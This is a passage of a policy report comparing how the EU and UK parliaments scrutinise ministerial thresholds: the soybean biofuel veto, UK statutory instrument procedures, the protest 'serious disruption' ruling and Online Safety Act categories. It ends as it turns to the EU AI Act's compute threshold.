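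The Commission suggested that producers could sell the oil for food, feed or industrial uses, or export it. Donau Soja replied that these markets are too limited, and that some crushers get up to 80 per cent of their soybean oil revenue from biofuel. Environmental groups took the Commission's side. In its position paper *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026), Transport & Environment called the industry's case weak and inaccurate, and noted that France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands were already phasing out soybean fuels. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the act was technical, so there was no official estimate to settle the matter. That reason is hard to defend for a measure that would have removed soybean oil from the renewable targets altogether.

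Parliament's economic case also conflicts with its environmental one. In the resolution, Parliament calls the biofuel market a key economic driver of soybean growing in the EU. It then argues that demand for meal, not biofuel, mainly drives soybean growing, and that the Commission therefore overstated the damage from soybean fuel. Fuel demand could matter more in Europe than elsewhere, but if losing it would make European farmers plant fewer soybeans, it presumably encourages planting in Brazil too.

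Like European producers, Argentina's oilseed industry wanted the veto. Gustavo Idígoras, who heads the industry's chamber, said his side had spent four months working with MEPs, governments and European companies, according to Perfil's *Alivio para el agro*. T&E blamed the result on "relentless, targeted lobbying".

The 10 per cent limit is meant to exclude fuels that don't reduce emissions, and crushers' lost income has no bearing on how much forest soybeans replaced. Members who voted for the veto because of that lost income politicised the classification, but those who did so because they distrusted the move to 2014 did not. Both groups could find something to support in the resolution.

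### The palm oil phase-down

The same act contained a timetable for phasing out high-risk fuels. The amount each country could count towards its targets would have fallen in equal steps, to 57.1 per cent in 2026, 28.6 per cent in 2028 and zero in 2030, apparently measured against the country's consumption in 2019. A country that used 70,000 tonnes of palm oil fuel in 2019 could have counted about 40,000 tonnes in 2026. The act also corrected the certification rules that the WTO panel had criticised.

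Parliament supported the corrections and the timetable for palm oil, and asked the Commission to keep both in a new version. But it could not amend the act, so it rejected them along with the soybean classification. If Parliament had been able to amend the act, it could have restored 2008 as the starting year and kept the timetable unchanged. The Commission could also have avoided the problem by adopting two separate acts.

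The veto did less damage than it might have, because palm oil is still on the high-risk list and the directive still requires its contribution to reach zero by 2030. The EU lost the yearly limits before that date, which were already late. According to UkrAgroConsult's *European Commission proposes phasing out palm- and soy-based biofuels by 2030* (2026), France, the Netherlands and Germany have excluded palm oil fuels from their national schemes since 2023. This probably made the veto easier to support than the one over diesel limits in 2016.

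A spokesperson for Parliament told OFI Magazine (2026) that the Commission would have to draft a new proposal. Argentine officials and exporters met EU officials on 16 July to present their ideas for the proposal, according to G4Food's *Brazilia cere UE să refacă regulile pentru biocombustibilii din soia*, and Brazil's environment minister has since asked for changes to the method. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published a new proposal. The 2019 rule therefore still applies, with its 2008 starting year and its 8 per cent figure for soybeans.

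## UK affirmative and negative procedures, and the definition of "serious disruption"

UK law has both a veto procedure and an approval procedure for delegated thresholds set by ministers, but the choice between them makes less difference than one might expect. The minister's party usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so MPs who want to reject a rule usually need some of the government's own supporters to vote against it. The European Commission has no such majority in the European Parliament, so MEPs could veto its soybean classification without defeating a government they supported. The unelected House of Lords often defeats the UK government on bills but hardly ever rejects its rules.

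### The negative and affirmative procedures

Ministers make most delegated legislation as statutory instruments. The enabling act sets the procedure for each power, according to UK Parliament's *Statutory instruments procedure in the House of Commons*.

Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and sends it to Parliament. It stands unless either House votes to annul it within a set period, usually 40 days. A member can propose annulment through a motion called a prayer, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable and need not find time for a debate. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a prayer from the official opposition will probably be debated, but one from a backbencher usually won't be. The Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, reports in *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (2021) that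 the Commons debated three prayers from Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, in the last week of the session in April 2021.

Under the affirmative procedure, the minister normally submits a draft and can sign it only after both Houses have approved it. Instruments on taxation go only to the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Chamber debate*. MPs debate many drafts in a Delegated Legislation Committee, a small group that the Commons sets up for the purpose. These committees reflect the composition of the House, so a government with a Commons majority also has a majority on every committee.

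Some acts let a minister use the made affirmative procedure in urgent cases. The instrument becomes law as soon as the minister signs it, but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days, according to w4mp's *Legislation*, a guide for MPs' staff. Ministers can also switch to this procedure late. The Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* describes how, in September 2019, they withdrew a draft that neither House had debated and replaced it with an instrument of the same name that took effect at once. The procedure would suit an emergency cut in a compute limit, but by the time Parliament voted, developers might already have stopped a run that the old limit allowed.

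A few acts use the super-affirmative procedure, which adds a stage before the vote. Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, for example, a minister may have to put a draft before Parliament for 60 days and consider what committees and others say about it. The minister can then revise the draft before asking for approval.

| Procedure | When the instrument becomes law | If Parliament never votes |
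|---|---|---|
| Negative | Without a vote, on a date the minister chooses | It stands |
| Draft affirmative | After approval, once the minister signs | It never becomes law |
| Made affirmative | As soon as the minister signs | It lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days |
| Super-affirmative | After comments on the draft, then approval | It never becomes law |

This chance to comment is about as close as Parliament usually gets to amending an instrument. The minister makes the instrument under a power that Parliament has already granted, and members vote only on whether to accept it. They can amend instruments only in rare cases, such as emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Otherwise, if members want a different number, they have to persuade the minister to withdraw the instrument and submit another. Ruling out amendments saves time, but it also discourages scrutiny.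 A Lords committee argued, in a report quoted in the High Court's *R (Liberty) v. SSHD* (2024), that MPs in particular have little incentive to debate legislation they cannot change.

Committees do much of the detailed checking. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks drafting and legality but not policy. In 2019 it found defective drafting in one of the government's urgent Brexit instruments, and the government admitted the mistake. The Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considers policy and can draw an instrument to the "special attention" of the House. Another Lords committee examines the powers that bills would give to ministers. None of these committees can stop an instrument, but their reports give opponents material for a debate.

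### Seventeen rejections in 170,000

Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said in 2016 that the UK Parliament had rejected only 17 of the 170,000 statutory instruments made since 1950, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. That is one in 10,000. In Kaeding's count, the European Parliament vetoed about one in 90 EU delegated acts.

The Commons last annulled an instrument under the negative procedure in 1979. Rejections under the affirmative procedure are also rare. Evidence before the High Court, which the government did not dispute, showed that the Commons rejected five affirmative instruments between 1950 and 2014, the last in 1978. The Lords rejected four, most recently in 2012. Earlier Lords rejections included an order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and two instruments on London elections in 2000, according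 to Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002).

Most instruments never need a vote. About 75 per cent fall under the negative procedure in normal sessions, according to the Hansard Society's *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer*. Hansard's *Statutory Instruments* lists 947 negative instruments, 180 affirmative instruments and 56 under no procedure for the 1983–84 session, a negative share of 80 per cent.

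The affirmative procedure guarantees a vote, but the debate is often short. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* found that the Commons spent a median of 20 minutes on affirmative instruments and 70 minutes on negative ones. The medians in the Lords were 46 and 76 minutes. In 37 cases the Commons debated affirmative instruments for ten minutes or less. The comparison is not quite fair, because members debate a negative instrument only if somebody objects to it, while they must deal with every affirmative instrument, including routine ones. Still, the figures suggest that opposition to a rule produces scrutiny more reliably than a compulsory vote does.

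Compulsory votes also take time that members could spend on more controversial rules. At one point during the preparations for Brexit, ministers had submitted 442 instruments, of which 245 needed approval. The Commons still had to arrange 118 debates of up to 90 minutes each, or up to 177 hours in total. A compute limit that experts revised every year would be a minor item in a queue like this unless MPs had a particular reason to pay attention to it.

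### Tax credits and the restraint of the Lords

The Lords have more power to block a statutory instrument than to block a bill. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, but those acts don't cover statutory instruments. If the Lords reject an instrument, it falls, even if the Commons has approved it. But by convention, peers reject instruments only in exceptional circumstances. This makes sense, because it would be odd for an unelected chamber to have a stronger veto over details than over whole laws.

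The most serious test of the convention came in October 2015, over regulations on tax credits, which were payments to working people on low incomes and to families with children. The government wanted to change the income thresholds that determined how much people received, and the regulations needed the approval of both Houses. The resulting cuts were worth £4 billion, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Review of Lords powers to follow tax credit Government defeat* (2015). Fox (2015), in *Licence to kill*, noted that a constitutional stand-off might depend on just 20 lines of legislation.

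UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on tax credits* records that the Commons had approved the regulations by 325 votes to 290. On 26 October the Lords defeated a motion to reject them outright by 310 votes to 99. They then voted by 307 to 277 not to consider the regulations until the government had responded to an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, and had considered ways to soften the effects. UK Parliament's *Lords discusses tax credits* (2015) gives both results. A further motion for delay and a consultation passed by 17 votes.

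Peers disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. Baroness Meacher, who moved the successful motion on the Institute's analysis, said the House had every right to table amendments to motions on any instrument, whatever its subject. Lord Deben asked her how many earlier motions of this kind had concerned the budget, according to Hansard's *Tax Credits (Income Thresholds and Determination of Rates) (Amendment) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). His question had some force, because the elected House has long had the final decision on taxes and spending. But the government had chosen to make the cuts through an instrument that needed the Lords' approval, when it could have used a finance bill, which the Lords cannot block.

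Legally, the Lords had only delayed the regulations, but a draft cannot become law without approval. The chancellor, George Osborne, dropped the cuts a month later. The government also ordered a review of the Lords' powers. The review recommended giving the Commons the last word on instruments, but ministers eventually decided not to legislate.

A conditional delay seems more useful than outright rejection for a technical threshold. The Lords said which analysis they wanted a response to, whereas a disapproval resolution in Congress cannot give a reason. If peers thought the efficiency data behind a compute limit were out of date, they could ask for newer data without voting for or against the limit. But the old limit would apply while they waited, and some developers might want peers to ask for that reason alone.

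### "More than minor" disruption

In 2023, ministers used the approval procedure to bring back a definition of "serious disruption" that the Lords had just voted down. The definition was a delegated threshold because it determined when the police could restrict a protest march or gathering.

Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a protest, such as a different route, if a senior officer reasonably believes that it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly breaks the conditions may be committing a crime. The Act did not define serious disruption. In 2022 Parliament added examples, such as a "significant delay" to deliveries of urgent goods or a "prolonged disruption" of access to essential services. It also let the home secretary change the examples and define the phrase by regulations, with the approval of both Houses.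 While the bill creating this power was in committee, the minister responsible, Victoria Atkins, told MPs that "the threshold will be clarified, not changed".

In early 2023, Parliament was already considering another bill, which would create new offences for protesters who lock themselves to things or dig tunnels. For those offences, the bill counted any hindrance that was "more than minor" as serious disruption, using wording devised by Lord Hope, a retired senior judge. The government tried to extend this wording to ordinary marches, but the Lords refused on 7 February by 254 votes to 240 (UK Parliament, *Public Order Bill*, 2023). In March, they kept it for the new offences, voting 233 to 222 against replacing "more than minor" with "significant".

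The government did not try to restore the defeated amendment in the Commons. On 27 April, before the bill became law, it submitted draft regulations with largely the same content under the 2022 power. The regulations would allow the police to restrict a march that might cause a "more than minor" hindrance to daily activities, including journeys, and to consider the cumulative disruption from several protests in the same area.

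The Home Office's forecast was hard to reconcile with its claim that it was only clarifying the law. The police had been imposing about 20 sets of conditions a year, and officials assumed that the regulations would raise this by between 20 and 50 per cent. They expected prosecutions for breaking conditions to rise from 907 to about 1,224 a year. The Home Office had no data on the effect, so these figures were assumptions. Clearer law alone might make officers more willing to use powers they already have, but an increase of a third is large for a clarification. The Home Office nevertheless said it had not held a full consultation because the regulations created no new powers, and it spoke mainly to police bodies, prosecutors and the roads agency.

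The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee concluded that the regulations lowered the threshold and that the consultation was inadequate. It knew of no earlier case in which ministers had used a statutory instrument to bring back something that Parliament had so recently rejected in a bill. The Home Office said it wanted a consistent definition across public order law. The committee replied that the Lords might have deliberately chosen different thresholds for different situations, which is a fair reading of their votes in February and March.

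### Approval with regret

The Commons approved the regulations on 12 June 2023 by 276 votes to 216, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2023). The Lords debated them the next day. Lord Coaker, who led for Labour, received an email at 2.27 that afternoon, after MPs had already voted, saying that the Home Office had revised its explanatory memorandum to answer the committee's criticisms.

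Coaker called the government's conduct a "constitutional outrage", but said that Labour would respect convention and not block the regulations. According to Hansard's *Public Order Act 1986 (Serious Disruption to the Life of the Community)* (2023), he added that a future Labour government would expect the same of its opponents. He moved an amendment that approved the regulations, regretted how the government had introduced them, and called on it to withdraw them. The amendment passed by 177 votes to 141. Seven Conservatives voted for it, as did Lord Hope, who still thought his wording was right but objected to using an instrument that nobody could amend.

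Baroness Jones of the Green Party then moved that the House refuse its approval, and lost by 154 votes to 68, according to UK Parliament's *Public Order Act 1986 (Serious Disruption to the Life of the Community)* (2023). Labour abstained. A majority of those voting, 177 peers, had just asked the government to withdraw the regulations. They would probably have won this vote too if they had been willing to reject the regulations, so the convention decided the outcome.

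The minister signed the regulations on 14 June. The government later cited the 177–141 vote in court as evidence that the Lords had approved the regulations. The amended motion contained the word "approving", but UK Parliament lists the vote as a government defeat.

### The courts quash the definition

Liberty, a civil liberties group, challenged the regulations within days. The High Court quashed them in May 2024 because they went beyond the power Parliament had granted and because the consultation had been one-sided. The Conservative government appealed, and the Labour home secretary who took office after the 2024 election continued the appeal, although her party had opposed the regulations in the Lords. In *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025), the Court of Appeal disagreed about the consultation, which it considered a sensible way to get the views of the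 police. But it agreed that the regulations exceeded the power, so they remained quashed.

The government argued that a power to make provision "about the meaning" of serious disruption covered any definition the words could have. Disruption can be more or less serious, it said, so the home secretary was entitled to decide how serious it had to be. Parliament had used "more than minor" in the law on locking-on and tunnelling, which seemed to prove that the words could have that meaning.

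Lord Justice Underhill rejected this in the full judgment, *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)* (2025). He thought that "serious" inherently implies a high threshold and "minor" a low one, so even a generous definition of serious disruption could not cover all disruption that was more than minor. He added that Parliament can give words unusual meanings in its own acts, but this doesn't mean that it has allowed a minister to do the same.

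He would have ruled against the government even if the words could have had the meaning the definition gave them. The word "serious" struck a balance between the right to protest and the interests of everybody else, and Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister change something so fundamental, particularly when people who broke the resulting conditions could face prosecution. The power also allowed a minister to amend an act of Parliament, and courts read such powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt, partly because Parliament examines instruments much less than bills.

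This reasoning is close to the EU's doctrine of essential elements, but it was easier to enforce. In England, the campaign group Liberty won the kind of ruling that Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed to get from the EU's highest court over the diesel limits. Even some conservative critics of the protest law thought the result was right. Ekins (2024) wrote in *The Government's court defeat on public order regulations* that Liberty deserved to win, although he considered its account of the judgment inaccurate.

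### How much the approval votes protected

The government had asked the High Court to give weight to both Houses' debate and approval of the regulations, but the judges refused. They treated the regulations as an act of the minister, which they could compare with the enabling statute in the usual way. Approval by both Houses therefore did not widen the minister's power. The judges also declined to assess how carefully Parliament had examined the text, because a court should not "mark Parliament's homework" and doing so might breach the constitutional rule against questioning parliamentary proceedings.

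The approval votes did help the government against another of Liberty's arguments, that ministers acted unlawfully by using an instrument to achieve what the Lords had refused to put in a bill. The High Court rejected this because the government had openly followed a procedure that Parliament created, and both Houses had voted for the result. So the UK has no general equivalent of the American ban on reissuing a cancelled rule. If Parliament rejected a compute limit in a bill, a minister with a suitable power could propose the same limit in an instrument a few weeks later.

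The votes also gave the definition legal force for 11 months before any court ruled on it. After the appeal, Liberty (2025) called on the government to review every arrest made under the regulations.

Parliament's inability to amend the regulations also disadvantaged the government. The High Court found nothing unlawful in the provisions on cumulative disruption, but it quashed them along with the rest of the regulations. If the Lords had been able to remove the words "more than minor" and approve everything else, those provisions might still be in force.

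The case was about an ordinary word, but a compute limit is a number, which has no natural meaning for a court to protect. A judge could still compare the number with the words around it. Under ControlAI's draft bill, for example, a minister who treated a trivial improvement in a dangerous ability as evidence of a material one might exceed the power, as the home secretary did. But if an act only told the minister to specify a number of operations, a court would have little to compare that number with, and the votes in Parliament would be almost the only check on the number chosen.

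### Proposals for reform and the government's defence

The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) calls the present system "no longer fit for purpose". The Society made 13 proposals after a review with a cross-party panel. A central one would replace the Commons' temporary Delegated Legislation Committees with permanent Regulatory Scrutiny Committees, as its chair explained on PoliticsHome. Members of a permanent committee could build knowledge of a subject, which would be especially useful for a threshold that changed every year. They could compare each new compute limit with the last one and check whether the previous forecast had been right, whereas MPs on a temporary committee may never have seen the earlier limit.

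The Society's *Delegated Legislation Review* also complains that departments face no penalty for poor explanatory documents. MPs approved the protest regulations, for example, on the basis of a memorandum that the Home Office rewrote the following day. Some MPs have separately proposed a committee to sift all instruments, so that the House could concentrate on the few that deserve its time. That would address the long queues and short debates, but the Hansard Society says such proposals have largely stalled because the Commons Procedure Committee could not get both front benches to engage with them. Governments benefit from easy approval, and opposition parties that expect to win the next election may not be eager to end it.

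Ministers have a case for the present system. Lord Sharpe, who defended the protest regulations in the Lords, pointed out that both Houses had granted the power, and that a Lords committee had recommended that the act include an initial definition, which ministers could later amend with Parliament's approval. He said the government needed to respond quickly as protesters changed their tactics. Slow marches by the climate group Just Stop Oil had taken up more than 13,770 police shifts and cost £4.5 million in six weeks. Sharpe also argued that the regulations let the elected House vote on a proposal that the Lords had defeated before MPs could consider it.

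Speed is a good argument for delegation in general, and it would be a stronger one for AI training than for slow marches. It was weaker in this case because the government already had a public order bill before Parliament and could have tried to restore the wording there. The argument about the elected House was weaker too, since MPs could have voted on the amendment if ministers had pursued it in the Commons. Sharpe was right that the police wanted clearer law, but the High Court noted that they had not asked for the threshold to be lowered to "more than minor". They had wanted a more precise definition of "serious", and the judges called the one that ministers chose "a recipe for uncertainty".

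## The UK's 2025 user thresholds for online platforms

The courts quashed the definition of serious disruption because the home secretary had gone further than the enabling act allowed. When the House of Lords debated user thresholds for online platforms in February 2025, peers complained that ministers had not gone far enough. Peers had changed the enabling act so that ministers could impose the strictest duties on small but dangerous platforms, but ministers had left those platforms out.

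### Who sets the thresholds

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires every service it covers to deal with illegal content and, where relevant, to protect children. It adds duties for services in three categories, and Category 1 carries the most. According to *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026), a Category 1 service must let users choose whether to verify their identity and whether to see content from unverified users. It must also protect journalism and political debate, guard against fraudulent advertising, enforce its own terms of service and publish a transparency report every year.

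The Act lets ministers set the thresholds for these categories, but they must follow an elaborate procedure, which Mr Justice Johnson (2025) describes in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had six months to research how easily, quickly and widely users' content spreads, and then had to advise the secretary of state. He had to put draft regulations before Parliament, and both Houses had to approve them under the affirmative procedure. According to its *Categorisation Impact Assessment*, Ofcom must then register every service that meets the thresholds, so it can't exempt a service because it seems harmless.

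The secretary of state must consider Ofcom's advice but does not have to follow it. If he departs from later advice on changing the thresholds, he must publish his reasons.

The thresholds are in the *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations* (2025):

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | More than 34 million | Uses a content recommender system |
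| 1, second route | More than 7 million | Uses a content recommender system and lets users forward or share content on the service |
| 2A | More than 7 million | Is a search engine, other than certain specialised ones |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Lets users send direct messages |

A content recommender system uses algorithms that determine or otherwise affect how users may encounter each other's content. The definition clearly covers social media feeds, but it is broad enough to include many other systems.

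### Where 34 million and 7 million came from

Ofcom found little existing research on what makes content spread, so it built its own data set. Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024) describes 101 services that each reached at least 5 per cent of UK internet users aged 15 and over in October 2023. Nine reached more than half of these users, and 52 reached more than a tenth. Researchers then visited the services to record their features, and found that 44 had recommender systems and 31 let users reshare content within the service.

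Staff removed the services' names before designing the thresholds, and checked the results against a list of names only afterwards. This is a sensible precaution against choosing a number to include or exclude a particular company.

Ofcom concluded that recommender systems and resharing matter most in spreading content. A recommender system can spread content widely on a very large service even if users don't reshare it, but may not be enough on a smaller one. Ofcom therefore advised that services with between 7 and 34 million users should qualify only if they also allow resharing.

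The evidence for the numbers was much weaker. Ofcom acknowledged that no research showed a point at which user numbers start to make a marked difference. It chose 34 million and 7 million because they are about half and a tenth of the UK population. It also estimated that 12 to 16 services would qualify, and took this as a sign that the thresholds struck the right balance. This is a reasonable way to design a regulation, but it doesn't show that 7 million is better than 6 or 9 million. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state, asked for more information about the advice, and Ofcom's chief executive replied by explaining how the regulator had developed and tested the user numbers (Dawes, 2024).

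Experts setting a compute limit would face the same difficulty. They could still choose a sensible number, but in doing so they would partly be deciding how many developers to regulate.

### "And" becomes "or"

In the original bill, the Category 1 thresholds depended on the risk of harm to adults. During the bill's passage, the government replaced this with a requirement that ministers consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. A platform also had to meet conditions on both its size and its features.

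On 19 July 2023 Baroness Morgan won a Lords vote to change one word so that a platform could qualify through its size "or" its features. Labour, then in opposition, supported the change. The Conservative minister, Lord Parkinson, opposed it, but the government later accepted it in the Commons. Lord Parkinson told the Lords that the secretary of state would now have "the discretion" to use either test or both.

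The regulations would still have to include a user number, but they could also let some services qualify without meeting one. A suicide forum with a few thousand members might then qualify because of its features. Ofcom considered this option and rejected it in a single paragraph, reasoning that content spreads less on a small service than on a large one with the same features.

This is true, but it concerns reach, and the peers were worried about severity. Forum users can persuade somebody to commit suicide without any of their posts going viral. Morgan pointed out that the Act requires ministers to take the spread of content into account but lets them consider other factors too. Her reading seems right, but her amendment gave ministers an option without obliging them to use it. If Parliament had wanted to guarantee a route for small platforms, it could have required one, or put risk back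 among the factors that ministers must consider.

### What ministers thought they could do

Ministers had doubts too, according to records described in Johnson's judgment. Donelan was initially unhappy that the advice would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub or small, risky services. After the 2024 election, Baroness Jones, a minister in the new Labour government, worried that it might cover services such as Google Maps and eBay. Officials looked for ways to exclude these outliers but warned that departing from the advice without more research could create loopholes.

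But Ofcom had told officials that it had no power to do that research until the first thresholds were in force. Jones accepted the recommendation "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act". The government could improve the evidence for its thresholds only after adopting them.

By February 2025 the government was giving Parliament two different explanations for leaving out small platforms. According to Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025* (2025), a minister told a Commons committee that the secretary of state "does not have the power to include them". Jones told the Lords that Morgan's amendment allowed a threshold without user numbers, but that setting one was not currently workable.

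Baroness Penn, a Conservative, asked which explanation was correct. If ministers lacked the power, promising to review the thresholds later was of little use, because Parliament would have to change the Act first. If they had the power, they were responsible for a policy choice and could not attribute it to Ofcom. Jones eventually confirmed that the secretary of state had made the decision, but would not share the government's legal advice.

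Her best argument was that Category 1 duties would do little about platforms that exist to promote suicide. Such a platform has no rule against that content, so a duty to enforce its own rules would change nothing. Its members want to see the content, so they would not use tools for avoiding it. She added that all services, however small, must deal with illegal content, and that Ofcom had set up a task force for small but risky ones.

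But Lord Clement-Jones, who led the opposition to the regulations, pointed out earlier in the debate that small platforms would also escape the duty to publish transparency reports. That duty would work regardless of what a platform's members wanted. Morgan had noted that some very harmful content is legal. Category 1 status would therefore have had some effect, though perhaps less than the peers hoped.

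### Approval with regret, again

Parliament had few chances to influence the draft before the vote. Lord Parkinson had promised in 2023 that the government would, where possible, share drafts with the relevant committees in advance. Lord Stevenson, who had worked on the bill for Labour, said the committees got only three days' notice. Jones thought the government had met the spirit of the promise by telling the committees that the regulations were coming, but three days is hardly enough for a committee to suggest a different threshold.

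The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025* records that ministers laid the draft on 16 December 2024. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee provided an information paragraph on it on 14 January 2025, and the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments considered it the next day. A Commons committee debated it on 4 February.

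On 24 February, Clement-Jones moved an amendment that approved the regulations but regretted the omission of small, high-risk platforms. It also called on the government to withdraw the regulations and write a new definition of Category 1. Peers passed it by 86 votes to 55. According to UK Parliament, 50 Liberal Democrats, 16 Conservatives, 12 crossbenchers and three Labour peers voted for it. Two of the Labour peers, Stevenson and Lord Knight, had worked on the bill from the front bench. All but two of the votes against came from Labour.

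The House then passed the amended motion, which approved the regulations. The secretary of state made them two days later, without the new definition, and they came into force the next day.

Lord Stevenson said the Lords could express its disagreement only through a regret amendment or a fatal motion, which would have stopped the regulations. There is a convention against fatal motions, and rejection would also have been a poor choice for these peers because there were no earlier thresholds to fall back on. No platform would have been in Category 1, including the giant social media companies that almost everybody wanted there. The search engine and messaging thresholds would have been lost too.

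Splitting the instrument would not have helped the peers, because they wanted to add something to it, and voting down even a narrow instrument can't do that. It could have helped in the soybean case, where the MEPs wanted to remove something from the Commission's text. Legislators who thought a compute limit missed small but dangerous AI models would have the same problem as the peers, since rejecting the limit would free the large models without covering the small ones.

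Setting conditions for approval, as the Lords did over tax credits in 2015, might have worked better. Peers could have refused to consider the regulations until ministers drafted a route for small platforms. But if ministers had replied that they needed more evidence, Ofcom would have said it couldn't do the research until Parliament approved the first thresholds.

Parliament had given ministers a choice, so peers overstated the legal case when they accused the government of defying Parliament's will. No one had overridden an expert estimate either. Stevenson suspected that the government was trying to please people "across the Atlantic", but the officials' advice suggests more ordinary reasons, fear of loopholes and a lack of research. The peers had a stronger complaint about who had made the political choice. Ofcom could use its data to show how size affects the spread of content, but not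 that spread matters more than severity. By following the advice so closely, ministers left much of that judgement to a technical document.

### Wikipedia's challenge

Unlike the peers who wanted the thresholds to cover more, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, argued that they covered too much. It estimated that about 26 million people in the UK used Wikipedia each month, well above the 7 million threshold. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, had been asking since the bill's committee stage whether Wikipedia would be in scope, and Jones still could not tell him.

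The uncertainty came from the definition of a recommender system. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed, for example, uses algorithms to sort new articles so that volunteers can check them. It arguably affects how users encounter each other's content, even though few readers see it and its purpose is to limit the spread of poor articles.

Category 1 status would be a serious problem for Wikipedia because many people contribute to each article. Wikipedia would have to let users filter out content from people who hadn't verified their identity, but the first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II has 11 authors. Removing the unverified contributions would leave many articles unreadable. To avoid Category 1 status by staying below 7 million users, Wikipedia would have to turn away almost three quarters of its British readers.

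The Foundation and an anonymous volunteer editor went to court in May 2025. They argued that the secretary of state had not properly considered how features such as the New Pages Feed affect the spread of content. They also argued that the thresholds were irrational and breached human rights, partly by treating a charity like a social media company. MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that the High Court rejected all four of their arguments on 11 August.

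On the first argument, Johnson held that the Act required only a general assessment, because there are too many services to examine every feature of each. On the second, he accepted that the thresholds might catch services whose content does not spread virally, but said that a broad rule can be rational even if it covers some harmless cases. No one had proposed a fully worked-out alternative. He also treated the approval votes in both Houses as one reason to be cautious about finding the decision irrational, but not as a bar to that finding. The votes therefore counted for slightly more than in the protest case, where the question was whether the minister had the power at all.

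Johnson observed that Parliament could have let Ofcom choose Category 1 services individually, since there were likely to be fewer than 20. Ofcom could then have left out Wikipedia and included a dangerous forum. But the companies chosen would have had less certainty, and Ofcom would have been easier to lobby. Lawmakers writing an AI law face a similar choice, because only a few developers train the largest models.

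The government won, but Johnson warned that his ruling "does not give Ofcom and the Secretary of State a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. If Ofcom could not avoid that result through its interpretation of the rules, the secretary of state might have to change the thresholds or exempt some services.

### The register of July 2026

Ofcom had hoped to publish its *Register of categorised services* by the end of 2024, but published it on 10 July 2026, after an election, 14 submissions to ministers and the court case. The register lists 11 Category 1 services: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Four search services are in Category 2A, and 24 services, including Pornhub, are in Category 2B. Amazon is not on the register.

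Wikipedia is only on a separate list of "emerging" services, which carries no extra duties. The list includes any service with at least 25.5 million UK users, which is 75 per cent of 34 million. Since Wikipedia has far more than 7 million UK users, Ofcom must have decided that it lacks a recommender system, a sharing feature or both, as the regulations define them. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for the Foundation, called this a "novel reading of the law" in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*. The Foundation still wants a permanent exemption because Ofcom could reverse its decision.

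The result for Wikipedia therefore depended on the meaning of a few words, not on the user numbers that Parliament had approved. The effect of a compute limit could similarly depend on its counting rules.

The slow timetable would also be a serious problem for a compute limit. Ofcom based its advice on user numbers from October 2023 and published the register 33 months later. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier illustration, it would fall by a factor of about 20 over that time. Most of the Category 1 duties are not yet in force, and the High Court heard that the codes of practice for them would not be in force until 2027.

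Telegram, 4chan and 8chan, which Clement-Jones had named as dangerous platforms that would escape the thresholds, are not on the register either. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) says that a few assessments are unfinished, so some services could still be added. But a forum with a few thousand members can't qualify under the present thresholds. Now that the first regulations are in force, Ofcom has the power to do more research, and the secretary of state can ask it to reconsider a route onto the register that doesn't depend on user numbers.

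## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and who may change it

The EU's AI Act normally puts a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations in its most strictly regulated class of such models. The European Commission can also add individual models that used less, whereas the UK thresholds do not let Ofcom add a small but dangerous forum to Category 1. The European Parliament and the Council can block a change to the threshold, but not the Commission's decision to add a model.

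### What follows from crossing the line

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 puts some of them in a stricter class called models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

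All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it
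- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

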